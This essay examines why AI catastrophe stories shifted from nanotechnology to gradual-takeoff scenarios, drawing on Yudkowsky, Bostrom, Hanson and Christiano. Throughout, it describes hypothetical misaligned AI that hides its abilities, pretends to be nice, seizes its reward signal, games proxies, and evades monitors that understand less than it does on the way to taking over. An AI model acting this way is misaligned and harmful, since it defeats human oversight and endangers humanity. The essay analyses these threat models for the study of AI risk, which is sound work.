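# Why AI Catastrophe Stories Moved Away from Nanotechnology: Ridicule or Different Views of Takeoff?

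## The nanotechnology scenario, takeoff and the disputed change

Researchers who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity have often explained the danger with a story. In the best-known early stories, a misaligned AI (a system whose goals conflict with human interests) becomes far more intelligent than people, designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, and uses them to kill everyone. Many later stories instead rely on things that already exist, such as money, hacking, robots, drones or disease, or name no method at all. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), published two such stories in 2019, in which AI systems gain influence over ordinary institutions until people cannot take it back. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument for the danger does not depend on any one weapon.

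People disagree about why the stories changed. One explanation is that critics mocked the idea of tiny robots until writers stopped mentioning it. Another is that authors like Christiano had long expected AI to take over gradually, so they had no use for a weapon suited to a sudden attack. A third is that writers wanted an argument that would hold even if nanotechnology proved impossible.

The reason for the change affects how far readers can trust the stories. If writers dropped the machines because they were mocked, but still believed in them, the published stories would not reflect their views. A reader who found a story about captured institutions unconvincing would be rejecting something its writer never thought was the main danger, and a chemist who showed that the machines could not work would be refuting an argument that its holders no longer made in public. If the writers meant what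 they wrote, readers can take the stories at face value and argue with them.

### From grey goo to "diamondoid bacteria"

The self-copying machines come from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to the word "nanotechnology". Drexler imagined building products with molecular precision and warned that a machine able to copy itself might get loose. Artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones could, he wrote, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This outcome became known as grey goo. Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had described a worst case so that readers attracted by the benefits would also consider the risks. His scenario did not involve AI, and a laboratory accident was enough to start the disaster.

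*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first attempt to quantify the danger. Freitas calculated that if a machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing else slowed it down, its descendants would convert the living world in about two hours. Waste heat is one thing that would slow the replicators or expose them. Replicators working slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming, roughly the point at which climate scientists would notice at once, would need about 20 months. Faster ones would run hotter and be detected sooner. Freitas concluded that every case he examined appeared to leave time for detection and defence. In the AI version of the story, a planner with its own reasons to avoid detection controls the machines.

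Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first saw nanotechnology as the threat and AI as the defence. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, in 1999 he forecast a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, put the chance of human extinction from it at 70% or more, and urged people to build a friendly AI quickly as protection.

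In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a scenario in which the AI itself builds the molecular machines. He argued that an AI that thinks much faster than people would gain little if it had to wait for human factories and workers, so it would look for a faster way to act on the physical world. Molecular machines would give it one, because each generation could build a better one. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take about a week once the AI could solve the basic design problem. He added that some other form of rapid infrastructure might also work.

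The same chapter contains a mechanism-agnostic argument, one that AI could disempower humanity whatever the weapon. This argument was already in the draft that Yudkowsky (2006) prepared two years earlier. He wrote that people tend to picture intelligence as the gap between a professor and a chief executive, when they should picture the gap between humans and other animals. To say that intelligence is no match for a gun is to talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans had no impressive claws or teeth, but they defeated lions and wolves with inventions that nothing in the animals' world foreshadowed. This kind of argument is at least as old as the AI version of the nanotechnology scenario, so later authors who used one did not have to invent it as a replacement.

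The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He mentions the nanotechnology route but sets out a more general sequence, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* divides into phases. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force in its own improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts in the open. It may acquire what Bostrom calls superpowers, meaning abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. His list includes economic productivity, since the AI would need money to take over. A separate chapter argues that disaster is the default outcome, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014) traces that argument to claims about agency and the goals a superintelligent agent might pursue.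 Those claims concern the AI's motives and do not specify what weapon it would use.

Later critics seized on the version in Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). In this version, an AI with internet access gets people to unwittingly help it make a first generation of molecular machines, which build more advanced ones. The end product is "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines of a stiff, diamond-like material that spread around the world, hide, and strike together. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". He appears to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in a September 2021 tweet, after telling versions of the story for about fifteen years.

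Yudkowsky presented this scenario as his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone if nothing in its goals held it back, not as a forecast. The claim is that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and that whatever it actually did would work at least as well from its own point of view. He chose nanotechnology because he thought others had already analysed in some detail what such machines could physically achieve. Showing that an AI would probably choose another method therefore does not refute the claim. But if the machines cannot work, as some physicists and chemists suspect, this lower bound fails, and the wider conclusion needs another example or an argument that does not require one.

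The example supported the claim that a powerful AI with even a modest channel to the outside world could become overwhelmingly strong "independent of human infrastructure". Independence is the harder part of the story to replace. AI Impacts, a research group, objected to the picture of everyone falling dead at once. It argued that an AI that did this in something like present society would likely doom itself too. Power stations and chip factories need people to run them. Self-replicating machines meet the objection because they would give the AI an industry as well as a weapon.

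The essay also uses nanotechnology as a measure of an AI's ability. Yudkowsky describes one dangerous level of AI as a system clever enough to build a nanosystem. He also argues that any project able to stop all its rivals from building a lethal AI would need a system about that powerful. A writer could therefore stop presenting nanomachines as the way an AI kills people but still use them as a measure of ability, and a search for the word alone would not distinguish the two uses. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, still discusses molecular machines and says people might class them as biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between.

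### Takeoff, speed and the size of the lead

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having capabilities far beyond human ones. In a fast takeoff, one system or small group pulls far ahead before AI has changed the wider world much. In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker systems transform the economy first. Writers also call this a slow or continuous takeoff, although it may last only a few years. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on everyone else.

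The argument over takeoff is older than most of the stories. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected a drawn-out change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach superintelligence in anything from hours to a few years. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay, summarises the exchange that followed and gives Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff, which is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by a little under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one means 100%. Christiano predicts that the four-year doubling will come first, but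 gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

Yudkowsky objects to the description of his side as predicting runaway growth. He mainly expects output to grow by about 5% a year until everyone dies, so economic statistics would never record an explosion. He expects this because governments can delay useful products such as self-driving cars for years, and because an AI planning a takeover would do well to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed.

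In practice, the two pictures differ in how much warning people get and who controls the outcome. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that something enormous is under way, test AIs somewhat weaker than humans, and bring in governments, but many competing firms and states shape the outcome and none of them controls it. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, and whoever has the first powerful system controls what happens, if anyone does. The nanotechnology scenario fits most naturally with a fast takeoff. An AI that arrives in a mostly unchanged world has no robot factories or automated armies to take over, so a writer has to explain where its physical power comes from.

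The words "fast" and "gradual" nevertheless run together the speed of progress, its continuity, and the lead that one actor holds over the others. Speed and continuity come apart in a piece of mathematics that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008, while denying that he meant it literally. Let *y* stand for an AI's capability, and suppose that

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*,

so that the more capable the AI is, the faster it improves. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where the constant *C* depends on the starting level. Capability runs to infinity at time *C*, yet at every moment before that the curve is smooth. Progress could hardly be faster, and it contains no jump.

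For that reason *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post from early 2020, reserves "discontinuous" for a step in capability or in its rate of growth. Most technologies improve without such steps. Early guns were in some ways worse than crossbows and improved gradually over centuries. A nuclear chain reaction, by contrast, does not happen until several components are in place together. The disagreement is over whether intelligence has such a threshold. Even smooth progress can surprise people who are watching the wrong measure. In the 2022 essay's example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

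Whether one actor leads is also a separate question. The published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky has one chapter on "hard takeoff" and another on "locality", meaning how far the change stays inside a single project. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also has a separate section on local and distributed intelligence explosions. A decisive lead does not require a jump, so someone who expects continuous progress can consistently expect one project to be able to take over the world. The 2020 post quotes a scenario in which the top companies stop publishing their discoveries and the leader's margin shrinks from a year to six months. By then innovation is so fast that a six-month lead is equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution.

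A view of takeoff also doesn't settle which weapon an AI would use. A commenter on that post asked whether a sudden explosion of intelligence would matter much if even a superintelligence couldn't make grey goo. The reply was that the explosion concerns intelligence, and that a much smarter AI could manipulate people until it controlled most of the world's productive capacity. This scenario combines a fast takeoff with ordinary means of gaining control. Gradualists, meanwhile, can believe that advanced nanotechnology will arrive late, after AI has changed everything else.

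### Two senses of "shift"

People who talk about a shift in AI catastrophe stories may mean that an author changed his example, as Drexler is documented to have done. By 2004 he was calling grey goo "an obsolete distraction". His reasons were partly technical and partly about public image. He and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has an incentive to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He also regretted the catchy name and wished he had described a machine like a desktop printer earlier, so that readers would not have pictured swarms of nanobugs. Drexler still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, but he had stopped regarding it as the main risk. Ridicule and fear had plainly affected how he wrote, but because his view of the risk had changed too, this was not a rhetorical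 retreat. An author's embarrassment over an example is weak evidence of such a retreat unless he still believes in the example.

The other meaning is that the field came to repeat different authors. The philosopher William MacAskill meant this when he said in a podcast interview that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that researchers had lost some confidence in a discontinuous takeoff but had kept most of the older reasoning. If Yudkowsky goes on describing nanomachines, Christiano never relied on them, and newcomers increasingly read Christiano, the typical story changes without either man retracting anything. Histories such as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* trace the thought of the whole field, and a change at that level is little evidence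 of any one writer's sincerity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper of March 2025, shows the newer habit by still listing nanotechnology as a destructive technology, but alongside bioweapons and drone swarms.

Ridicule might push an author into leaving out what he believes, or it might lead editors, funders and readers to pass over authors who mention nanobots and promote others who had never found them persuasive. In the second case, ridicule would have changed the public story without making anyone insincere, and the charge that the stories misreport their authors' beliefs would be wrong.

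### What each explanation predicts

A writer in rhetorical retreat and a writer who wants a mechanism-agnostic argument can produce the same text, since both think nanomachines are possible but leave them out. The difference is how much the writer's own estimate of the danger depends on nanomachines. Both explanations can also be true, of different authors or of one author at different times, so the table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

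| Main cause | Timing | Authors' stated beliefs | Writers who still expect a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Authors who used nanomachines drop them after the mockery begins or grows | In private, or when asked directly, authors still treat nanomachines as a leading danger | They drop or disguise the example too, since they face the same mockery |
| Long-held expectation of gradual takeoff | Gradualist views are on record before the new stories, whatever the level of mockery | The stories match what the authors say they expect, and there is no earlier nanotechnology story to abandon | They keep nanomachines or something equally swift |
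| Wish for an argument that needs no single weapon | The change comes when authors set out a full case for sceptical readers | Authors grant that nanomachines are possible and say that the conclusion holds without them | They may keep the example, but they say that the argument does not rest on it |

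## The case that ridicule changed the stories

Ridicule could have changed the stories even if no one refuted them. A speaker might tell an audience that an AI could kill everyone with microscopic machines. Some listeners find the machines absurd and reject the whole argument, including the parts that don't depend on the machines. The speaker notices and opens the next talk with hacking or money instead. People who enter the field later learn the new version and repeat it, often without knowing there was an older one. After some years, most published stories rely on ordinary means, although the people who first made the change may still think nanomachines are the more likely danger.

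Listeners who react this way are making a logical mistake, because Yudkowsky offered the machines only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. But the reaction is understandable, because few people can check a claim about how an AI gets its goals. They judge a speaker by the claims they feel able to assess, and confident talk of diamond-like bacteria can make him seem careless about evidence. An advocate who sees this has a reason to drop the example even if he fully believes it, and he can do so without lying, since a twenty-minute talk can't cover everything.

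The example also had a poor reputation from the start, since Drexler already regretted the name "grey goo" before Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on AI.

### What the critics mocked

If ridicule drove out nanomachines in particular, critics should have singled them out, and some did. In one forum discussion, Yudkowsky had suggested that people might use a narrowly trained AI to build nanotechnology and prevent anyone from making a more dangerous system. A reader who had always taken "nanotech" as a stand-in for whatever an advanced AI might invent asked how he could be confident that such technology was physically possible. The reader added that several posts by AI sceptics were circulating on social media, and that they cited Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a key reason for rejecting the whole argument. This reaction fits the ridicule explanation, though the reader's account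 is second-hand and does not identify the posts.

Mockery of nanomachines also appears on SneerClub, a forum whose members make fun of the online community around Yudkowsky. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The thread *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?* was started by a member who enjoyed the jokes but took the risks seriously. Someone replied by asking which risks he meant, and listed some they evidently found real, such as governments identifying dissidents and automated weapons killing civilians. They contrasted these with a data centre that becomes a "magical superintelligence" within hours and wipes out all life with a "nano-robotic virus".

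The reply ridicules the weapon, the speed of the change, and the near-magical intelligence. A writer who removed the virus would still have to defend the other two. The statement did not describe any weapon, so the critic supplied the nanomachines from memory. Leaving out a notorious example may give an advocate little protection, because opponents will put it back. Advocates may still have dropped the example without realizing this.

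Other critics dismissed the idea of an AI takeover altogether. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* calls fears that machines will rule us or wipe us out a misunderstanding of AI and a distraction from "more mundane but far more likely risks". Its examples from fiction are frightening without nanotechnology: HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

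Social pressure inside companies could be just as general. A researcher who had worked at a large technology company's AI laboratory recalled that bringing up the safety of highly capable AI was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting and thought it rude to suggest that their work was a problem. Raising it also marked the speaker as "one of those LessWrong people", after the forum where Yudkowsky and others publish. A colleague who avoided the subject to fit in would have avoided Christiano's stories too.

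*The Terminator* poses a further difficulty for the ridicule explanation. The film made robots and nuclear weapons the standard joke about dangerous AI, even though both already exist. If writers had simply dropped whatever sounded like a film, armed robots should have gone first, yet many of the later stories feature robots and drones. A defender of the explanation could answer that drones are now in the news and no longer sound fantastic, whereas self-copying machines still do. That is plausible, but it means that people ridicule what is unfamiliar, and an author may also prefer familiar technology because they think an AI would use what already exists.

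### How advocates adapted to their audiences

Advocates certainly thought about how they sounded. *AI risk summary published in “The Conversation”*, a short account for the public, says the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator". The reason it gives is that the film's robot is strong, armoured and hard to stop but lacks extreme intelligence, the one quality people need to worry about. It does not cite embarrassment. Distancing AI risk from science fiction in this way did not push anyone towards ordinary means, because the nanotechnology scenario also relies on extreme intelligence.

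By 2022, avoiding comparisons between AI risk and *Terminator* was common enough for a blogger to object. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, skluug (2022) described a consensus among leading communicators that the comparison harmed public understanding. skluug disagreed with that consensus, while admitting to having "zero relevant expertise". The post's example was a 2021 podcast in which Matthew Yglesias interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper about AI risk. Yglesias later agreed with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, because he thought the problem of aligning an AI was a major part of the first two films. He conceded that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights, so the comparison may remind them of the wrong part of the story.

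People who replied to skluug disagreed about whom advocates were trying to convince. One commenter, quoted in *Followup on Terminator*, thought machine-learning engineers and policy specialists mattered most and that the better message for them was probably "no, not like Terminator". Another thought the choice depended on how hard the alignment problem turned out to be. If solving it required large sums from a democratic government, advocates would need broad public support, and a familiar film might help win it. Elsewhere, a commenter said that most people he talked to already found it obvious, because of Skynet and *The Matrix*, that nobody should build a godlike AI. He wondered why advocates didn't take advantage of this.

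Advocates could therefore feel pressure to avoid science fiction with specialists and to return to it with a general audience. The pressure from specialists probably affected the written arguments more, because specialists were the ones who read them. One member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, was worried about AI but reported that the topic "polls badly" among friends who followed GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He wondered whether someone could reframe it to sound less objectionable. His friends objected to AI risk as a cause, and he didn't mention nanomachines.

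*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarassment* ranks catastrophes by how embarrassing it would be for humanity to fail to prevent them, not by how embarrassing the stories are to tell. A disaster that people could easily have avoided is more embarrassing than one that would have defeated their best efforts, however strange either sounds. The post therefore provides no evidence that its author avoided ridicule. It also records a shift toward deliberately blunter language. AI companies had begun to use "safety" and "alignment" for work that had little to do with human extinction, and some researchers responded by adopting the term "AI notkilleveryoneism".

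The clearest case of a writer replacing the example is a post answering sceptics who found it inconceivable that a hostile superintelligence could end the human race. The writer notes that the usual answers involve "magical" technologies such as nanotechnology, and says they are probably wrong because advances in ordinary weapons would be enough. In his scenario, a company relies on an AI adviser it does not understand. The adviser secretly gains control of rival companies' systems and supplies all of them with improvements. Governments and businesses then compete to automate their economies and armies. By the time the AI turns on people, human experts are watching screens that show false information, as Iranian nuclear technicians did during the Stuxnet computer worm attack.

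The author plainly wanted a story that sceptics would believe, but he also argued for it on its merits. Killing people would be easier for the AI than replacing the human workers it depends on, so a believable story has to explain how the economy becomes automated. He thought this could take days or twenty years. He could have changed the example to convince sceptics and also thought the new one was better, and his stated beliefs match the story he told.

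### The exchange under "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* repeatedly mentions nanotechnology, including where the argument does not need it. For example, he warns against training a powerful AI to maximise a reward signal, because the AI could do best by seizing control of the signal. He illustrates this with an AI that uses nanotechnology to kill everyone before they know they are in a battle. The warning would still apply if the AI used any other method, but a reader who considers nanotechnology absurd might dismiss the example without considering the warning.

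One commenter wrote that advocates of alignment work "really underestimate" how off-putting others find talk of science-fictional technology. Another replied that if humanity can't talk about things that sound like science fiction, "then we just die". On this view, the defining feature of artificial general intelligence is that it makes other new technologies possible, so no accurate account of it could sound normal for long.

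The reply objects to opening with normal-sounding material and introducing stranger ideas only once people are committed. It calls this strategy dishonest or manipulative and warns that it would encourage people to distrust one another. The strategy would also be hard to carry out, because much of the field's discussion is public and newcomers read the same posts as veterans, so nobody can control the order in which people meet the ideas. Some of the main arguments have no normal-sounding version, and an advocate who wanted to sound normal would have to drop them or substitute weaker ones. Perceptive readers would notice the weakness and leave, though they might have stayed for a strange argument stated frankly.

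The same commenter also doubted the plan to keep the whole field respectable now and turn to stranger topics later. Nobody, the commenter argued, had said what would trigger the change or why a large field used to respectable topics would go along with it. In the meantime, the field would fill up with false beliefs and less relevant work.

The commenter who replied had the impression that much work had gone into softening ideas so that they sounded less weird, and relatively little into stating them candidly and defending them. This gives the ridicule explanation some support, as testimony from inside the field that something like rhetorical retreat was common. However, the commenter offered only an impression and named no writer or text, so the reply cannot show who had retreated or whether nanotechnology was among the ideas they softened.

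The answer to the charge of dishonesty was that nobody had to misrepresent anything. One commenter, who was not convinced that advanced nanotechnology was feasible, thought it prudent to argue from more clearly plausible routes to takeover while still telling people to expect strange things from something much smarter than they are. An advocate needs only one sufficient method to show that an AI could take over, so it makes sense to choose the one listeners are least likely to dispute. The critic of softening partly agreed, saying that someone who thinks nanotechnology will probably matter, but doesn't need it for the argument at hand, may emphasize something else. That person should still "at least mention nanotech" and can admit that it sounds weird.

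Both positions allow an advocate to lead with an ordinary example, but they differ on what he should tell the audience afterwards. Leaving nanomachines out is misleading if he considers them the main danger, but not if he doubts that they are possible.

Such an omission could also lead people to support the wrong policies. In another discussion, a commenter thought that audiences had more trouble with Yudkowsky's scenarios than with Christiano's, but he considered the faster scenarios relevant to regulation because they might happen sooner and be harder to see coming. Another commenter replied that the measures useful against a sudden takeover hardly overlap with those useful against a gradual loss of control. A third added that it is especially hard to pass laws against something that has never happened and sounds like implausible science fiction. Advocates who feared a sudden takeover but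 described a gradual loss of control could therefore persuade their audience and still get laws that did not address what they feared.

Other comments under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* show that people can make the same request for different reasons. One reader wanted an argument for how an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful that did not rely on nanotechnology and assumed only existing computing power. He worried that designing nanomachines might require simulations too large to run. This is a technical objection, and an author who removed nanomachines to answer it would be improving the argument.

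A commenter called lc came much closer to recommending a retreat. He thought the field's focus on superintelligence was "literally true" but bad for outreach. He had found it more convincing to say that people would lose even to AIs with an IQ of 110, because the AIs could coordinate with one another far better than humans do. He was proposing to play down something he believed because he thought it put people off. But that belief was about how intelligent the AI would be, not about nanotechnology, and he made the proposal in public.

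Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from his own audiences. When a reader complained that parts of the essay were insulting and counterproductive, he replied that he had spent years being politer, and people had nodded along and gone on living their lives. Other readers disagreed about whether his bluntness worked. A machine-learning student said the essay would scare away the person most likely to solve the problem, while another reader said it had led him to make different life decisions. The dispute was mainly about tone and pessimism, which could repel a reader who had no objection to nanotechnology.

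### Whether Christiano or Carlsmith gave way

These discussions show that advocates felt pressure and that some adapted. None shows that Christiano or Carlsmith removed nanomachines from a story or an argument to avoid ridicule. Christiano's 2022 remark about "less sci fi" risks shows only that he knew some risks sound more like science fiction than others. People also respond to embarrassment differently. Yudkowsky faced the same audiences and kept molecular machines in his account, although he later changed some of his wording.

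Ridicule might also have made gradual change more comfortable to believe in. A post published later in June 2022 lists ways in which machine-learning researchers avoid sounding like "a sci-fi weirdo". One is to say that AI's effects will arrive gradually, over many years, because this isn't science fiction. If that is why people expect a gradual takeoff, ridicule would partly explain the different views of takeoff too. Even an author's sincere belief in gradual progress could come from wanting to seem respectable.

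The same post gives a reason to doubt that this happened to Christiano. Its author distinguishes his view from a comfortable future like the one in the cartoon The Jetsons, in which people take 50 to 250 years to reach human-level AI and just as long to go beyond it. According to the post, Christiano expects some years of slow change that leave time for preparation, then faster and faster change and an extremely rapid endgame. Most people would find that forecast strange, and someone who chose his views to escape mockery would have had little reason to settle on it when a much more respectable kind of gradualism was available.

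Stronger evidence of rhetorical retreat would have to connect an author's private beliefs with what he left out in public. For Christiano, it might be a draft of the 2019 stories that included nanomachines, along with a message explaining that he had cut them because readers would laugh. It might also be a private estimate from the same period that nanomachines were among the likeliest causes of catastrophe, or an admission years later that he had left them out to avoid ridicule. A draft alone would prove less in Carlsmith's case, because a writer who wants an argument that doesn't depend on a particular mechanism would cut a passage on nanomachines even if nobody had laughed at it.

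People sometimes admit to holding back for social reasons. The researcher who described the laboratory lunches ended by saying that he had a strategic suggestion but would not share it, because it was unpopular and he lacked the "social capital" on the forum to risk it. A similar statement from Christiano or Carlsmith about nanomachines would be strong evidence that ridicule changed the stories.

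Ridicule could instead have influenced which authors the field repeated. Showing this would require evidence that editors, funders and the people who write reading lists for newcomers passed over Yudkowsky's essays because of the nanomachines and chose Christiano's.

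## The case that Christiano's stories followed from his view of takeoff

If Christiano's stories came from his view of takeoff, he should have held that view before he wrote them. He should also expect a different kind of catastrophe when he imagines a faster takeoff. Readers can check both predictions because he wrote about takeoff and catastrophe for roughly ten years.

### Hanson and the early essays

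Hanson argued for gradual change before Christiano did. He and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 and debated in person in 2011, and a book collects their posts and a transcript of the debate. Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows how people could gradually lose their place in the economy because machines undercut them, without any machine attacking anyone. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. They make the remaining human work more productive, so wages rise. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices.

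When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's case came from the same "hostile universe" as Hanson's. A resemblance doesn't prove that Christiano took his view from Hanson, but Christiano's early essays on AI also start from wealth, wages and growth.

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (May 2014), Christiano observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. He thought AI might change this, so that whoever held resources soon after human-level AI arrived could shape the world for a very long time. One reason was that each generation has little control over the next, because people barely understand the biology that produces their successors, but they would probably understand and control machines of their own design much better. He also considered a world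 in which cheap machine intelligence had pushed wages below what a person needs to live on, leaving people who owned nothing with no way to support themselves.

His other early essay, *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, is dated August 2014, although another copy is dated August 2013. The three impacts are faster growth, lower wages, and a future shaped partly by machines' decisions. Christiano considered the first two fairly likely and, on balance, good for people. He considered the third more speculative and probably harmful, but more important in the long run. He added that "none of these changes are likely to occur in discrete jumps".

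Christiano's catastrophe stories, published five years later, were about the third impact. He had already published his expectation of gradual change and applied it to loss of control as well as to economic growth.

### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed that a takeoff counts as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within one year.

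The test does not require steady growth. Suppose growth rises to 10%, 16%, 22% and 30% in four successive years. Output is then 1.10 × 1.16 × 1.22 × 1.30 ≈ 2.02 times its starting level, which completes a four-year doubling. If growth is 50% the next year and 100% the year after, the first one-year doubling is complete two years after the four-year doubling. This takeoff is gradual by Christiano's definition, even though annual growth goes from 10% to 100% within six years. In the fast takeoff he describes for contrast, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3,000%, the economy grows to 31 times its size in a year.

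The definition is about the order of events, so someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still think very little time remains. Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems transform it before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky thought this was a misleading way to put it. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today, because they expect superintelligence to be further off.

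Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that earlier AIs had already transformed.

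He supported this with an economic argument. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform it, because that company would have six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain a large military advantage, and then used it to take what the later company had.

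The nanotechnology scenario needs one AI to invent a decisive weapon while the rest of the world is much as it is today. If Christiano is right, the world will already have changed by then, because companies and governments will have had almost equally capable AIs for some time, and every reason to use them. This argument does not require nanomachines to be impossible, and it applies equally to any other weapon that only one AI could build.

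The second step is more doubtful. A slightly worse AI might have far less effect, just as a key that almost fits doesn't open the door. This became Christiano's main dispute with Yudkowsky in 2021.

### The two parts of the 2019 post

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, about a year after the takeoff essay. He began with what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He thought failure would probably not look like this, and tried to describe something more realistic. He objected to the surprise and speed in the stereotyped image, which did not include nanomachines or any other particular weapon.

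The first part is about goals that people can measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because nobody can quickly score the result. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crime, and to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources. Machine learning (training a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand) will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can search through huge numbers of strategies for the one that scores best.

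People will therefore rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for giving consumers something of value, and eventually profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces try to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and in time do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with advisers who only convince them that they have.

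For a while, people notice these problems and improve the proxies. But the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair by reasoning, so people automate the repairs, which also aim at something measurable. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people argue over whether anything is wrong, since they really are getting richer and the forces at work still look much like corporate lobbying. In this story, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may never be a day when everyone agrees that humanity has lost control.

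In the second part, some of the AI systems begin to seek influence for themselves. Training tries out an enormous number of ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. A system that wants influence will perform well, because doing what its trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He worried partly because a wide variety of goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is much more specific. But training changes systems a little at a time, so an AI might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

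Once such systems exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitoring works only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. When AIs are more sophisticated than people, other AIs have to monitor them, and training may have made some of those monitors influence-seekers too.

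These systems behave well at first, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one causes a scandal, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people fix small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more. Eventually the world depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. After that, influence-seeking systems gain more by preparing for the aftermath of a collapse than by cooperating with human institutions.

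A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would then probably start the collapse. A few automated systems misbehave in response to the shock and make it worse. As conditions move further from the other systems' training conditions, more of them fail, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. Afterwards humanity shares the world with powerful systems it can't get rid of. Christiano called this "going out with a bang" and expected it to involve a lot of obvious destruction. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order, find that nobody carries it out, and discover that any response they attempt depends on the same machines.

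Christiano's account depends on AI being in wide use before disaster strikes, as he said near the beginning. He wrote that with fast enough takeoff, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature", because wide deployment becomes less likely the faster things go. He thought the basic problems would be much the same, but would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

That condition is the most direct evidence that his view of takeoff shaped the story. He says which assumption leads to captured institutions and cascading failures, and what he would expect if it were false. If he had chosen ordinary means of catastrophe only to avoid mockery, he would have had no reason to tell readers when the stereotype might come true.

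It also means that Christiano thought something like the older story was a real possibility. He put the probability of a fast takeoff, by the economic definition, at about one third, though "fast enough" for the caricature may mean something faster. He reasonably spent most of the post on the case he thought more likely and a few sentences on the other, but readers who remember only the captured institutions will underestimate how dangerous he thought a sudden takeoff could be.

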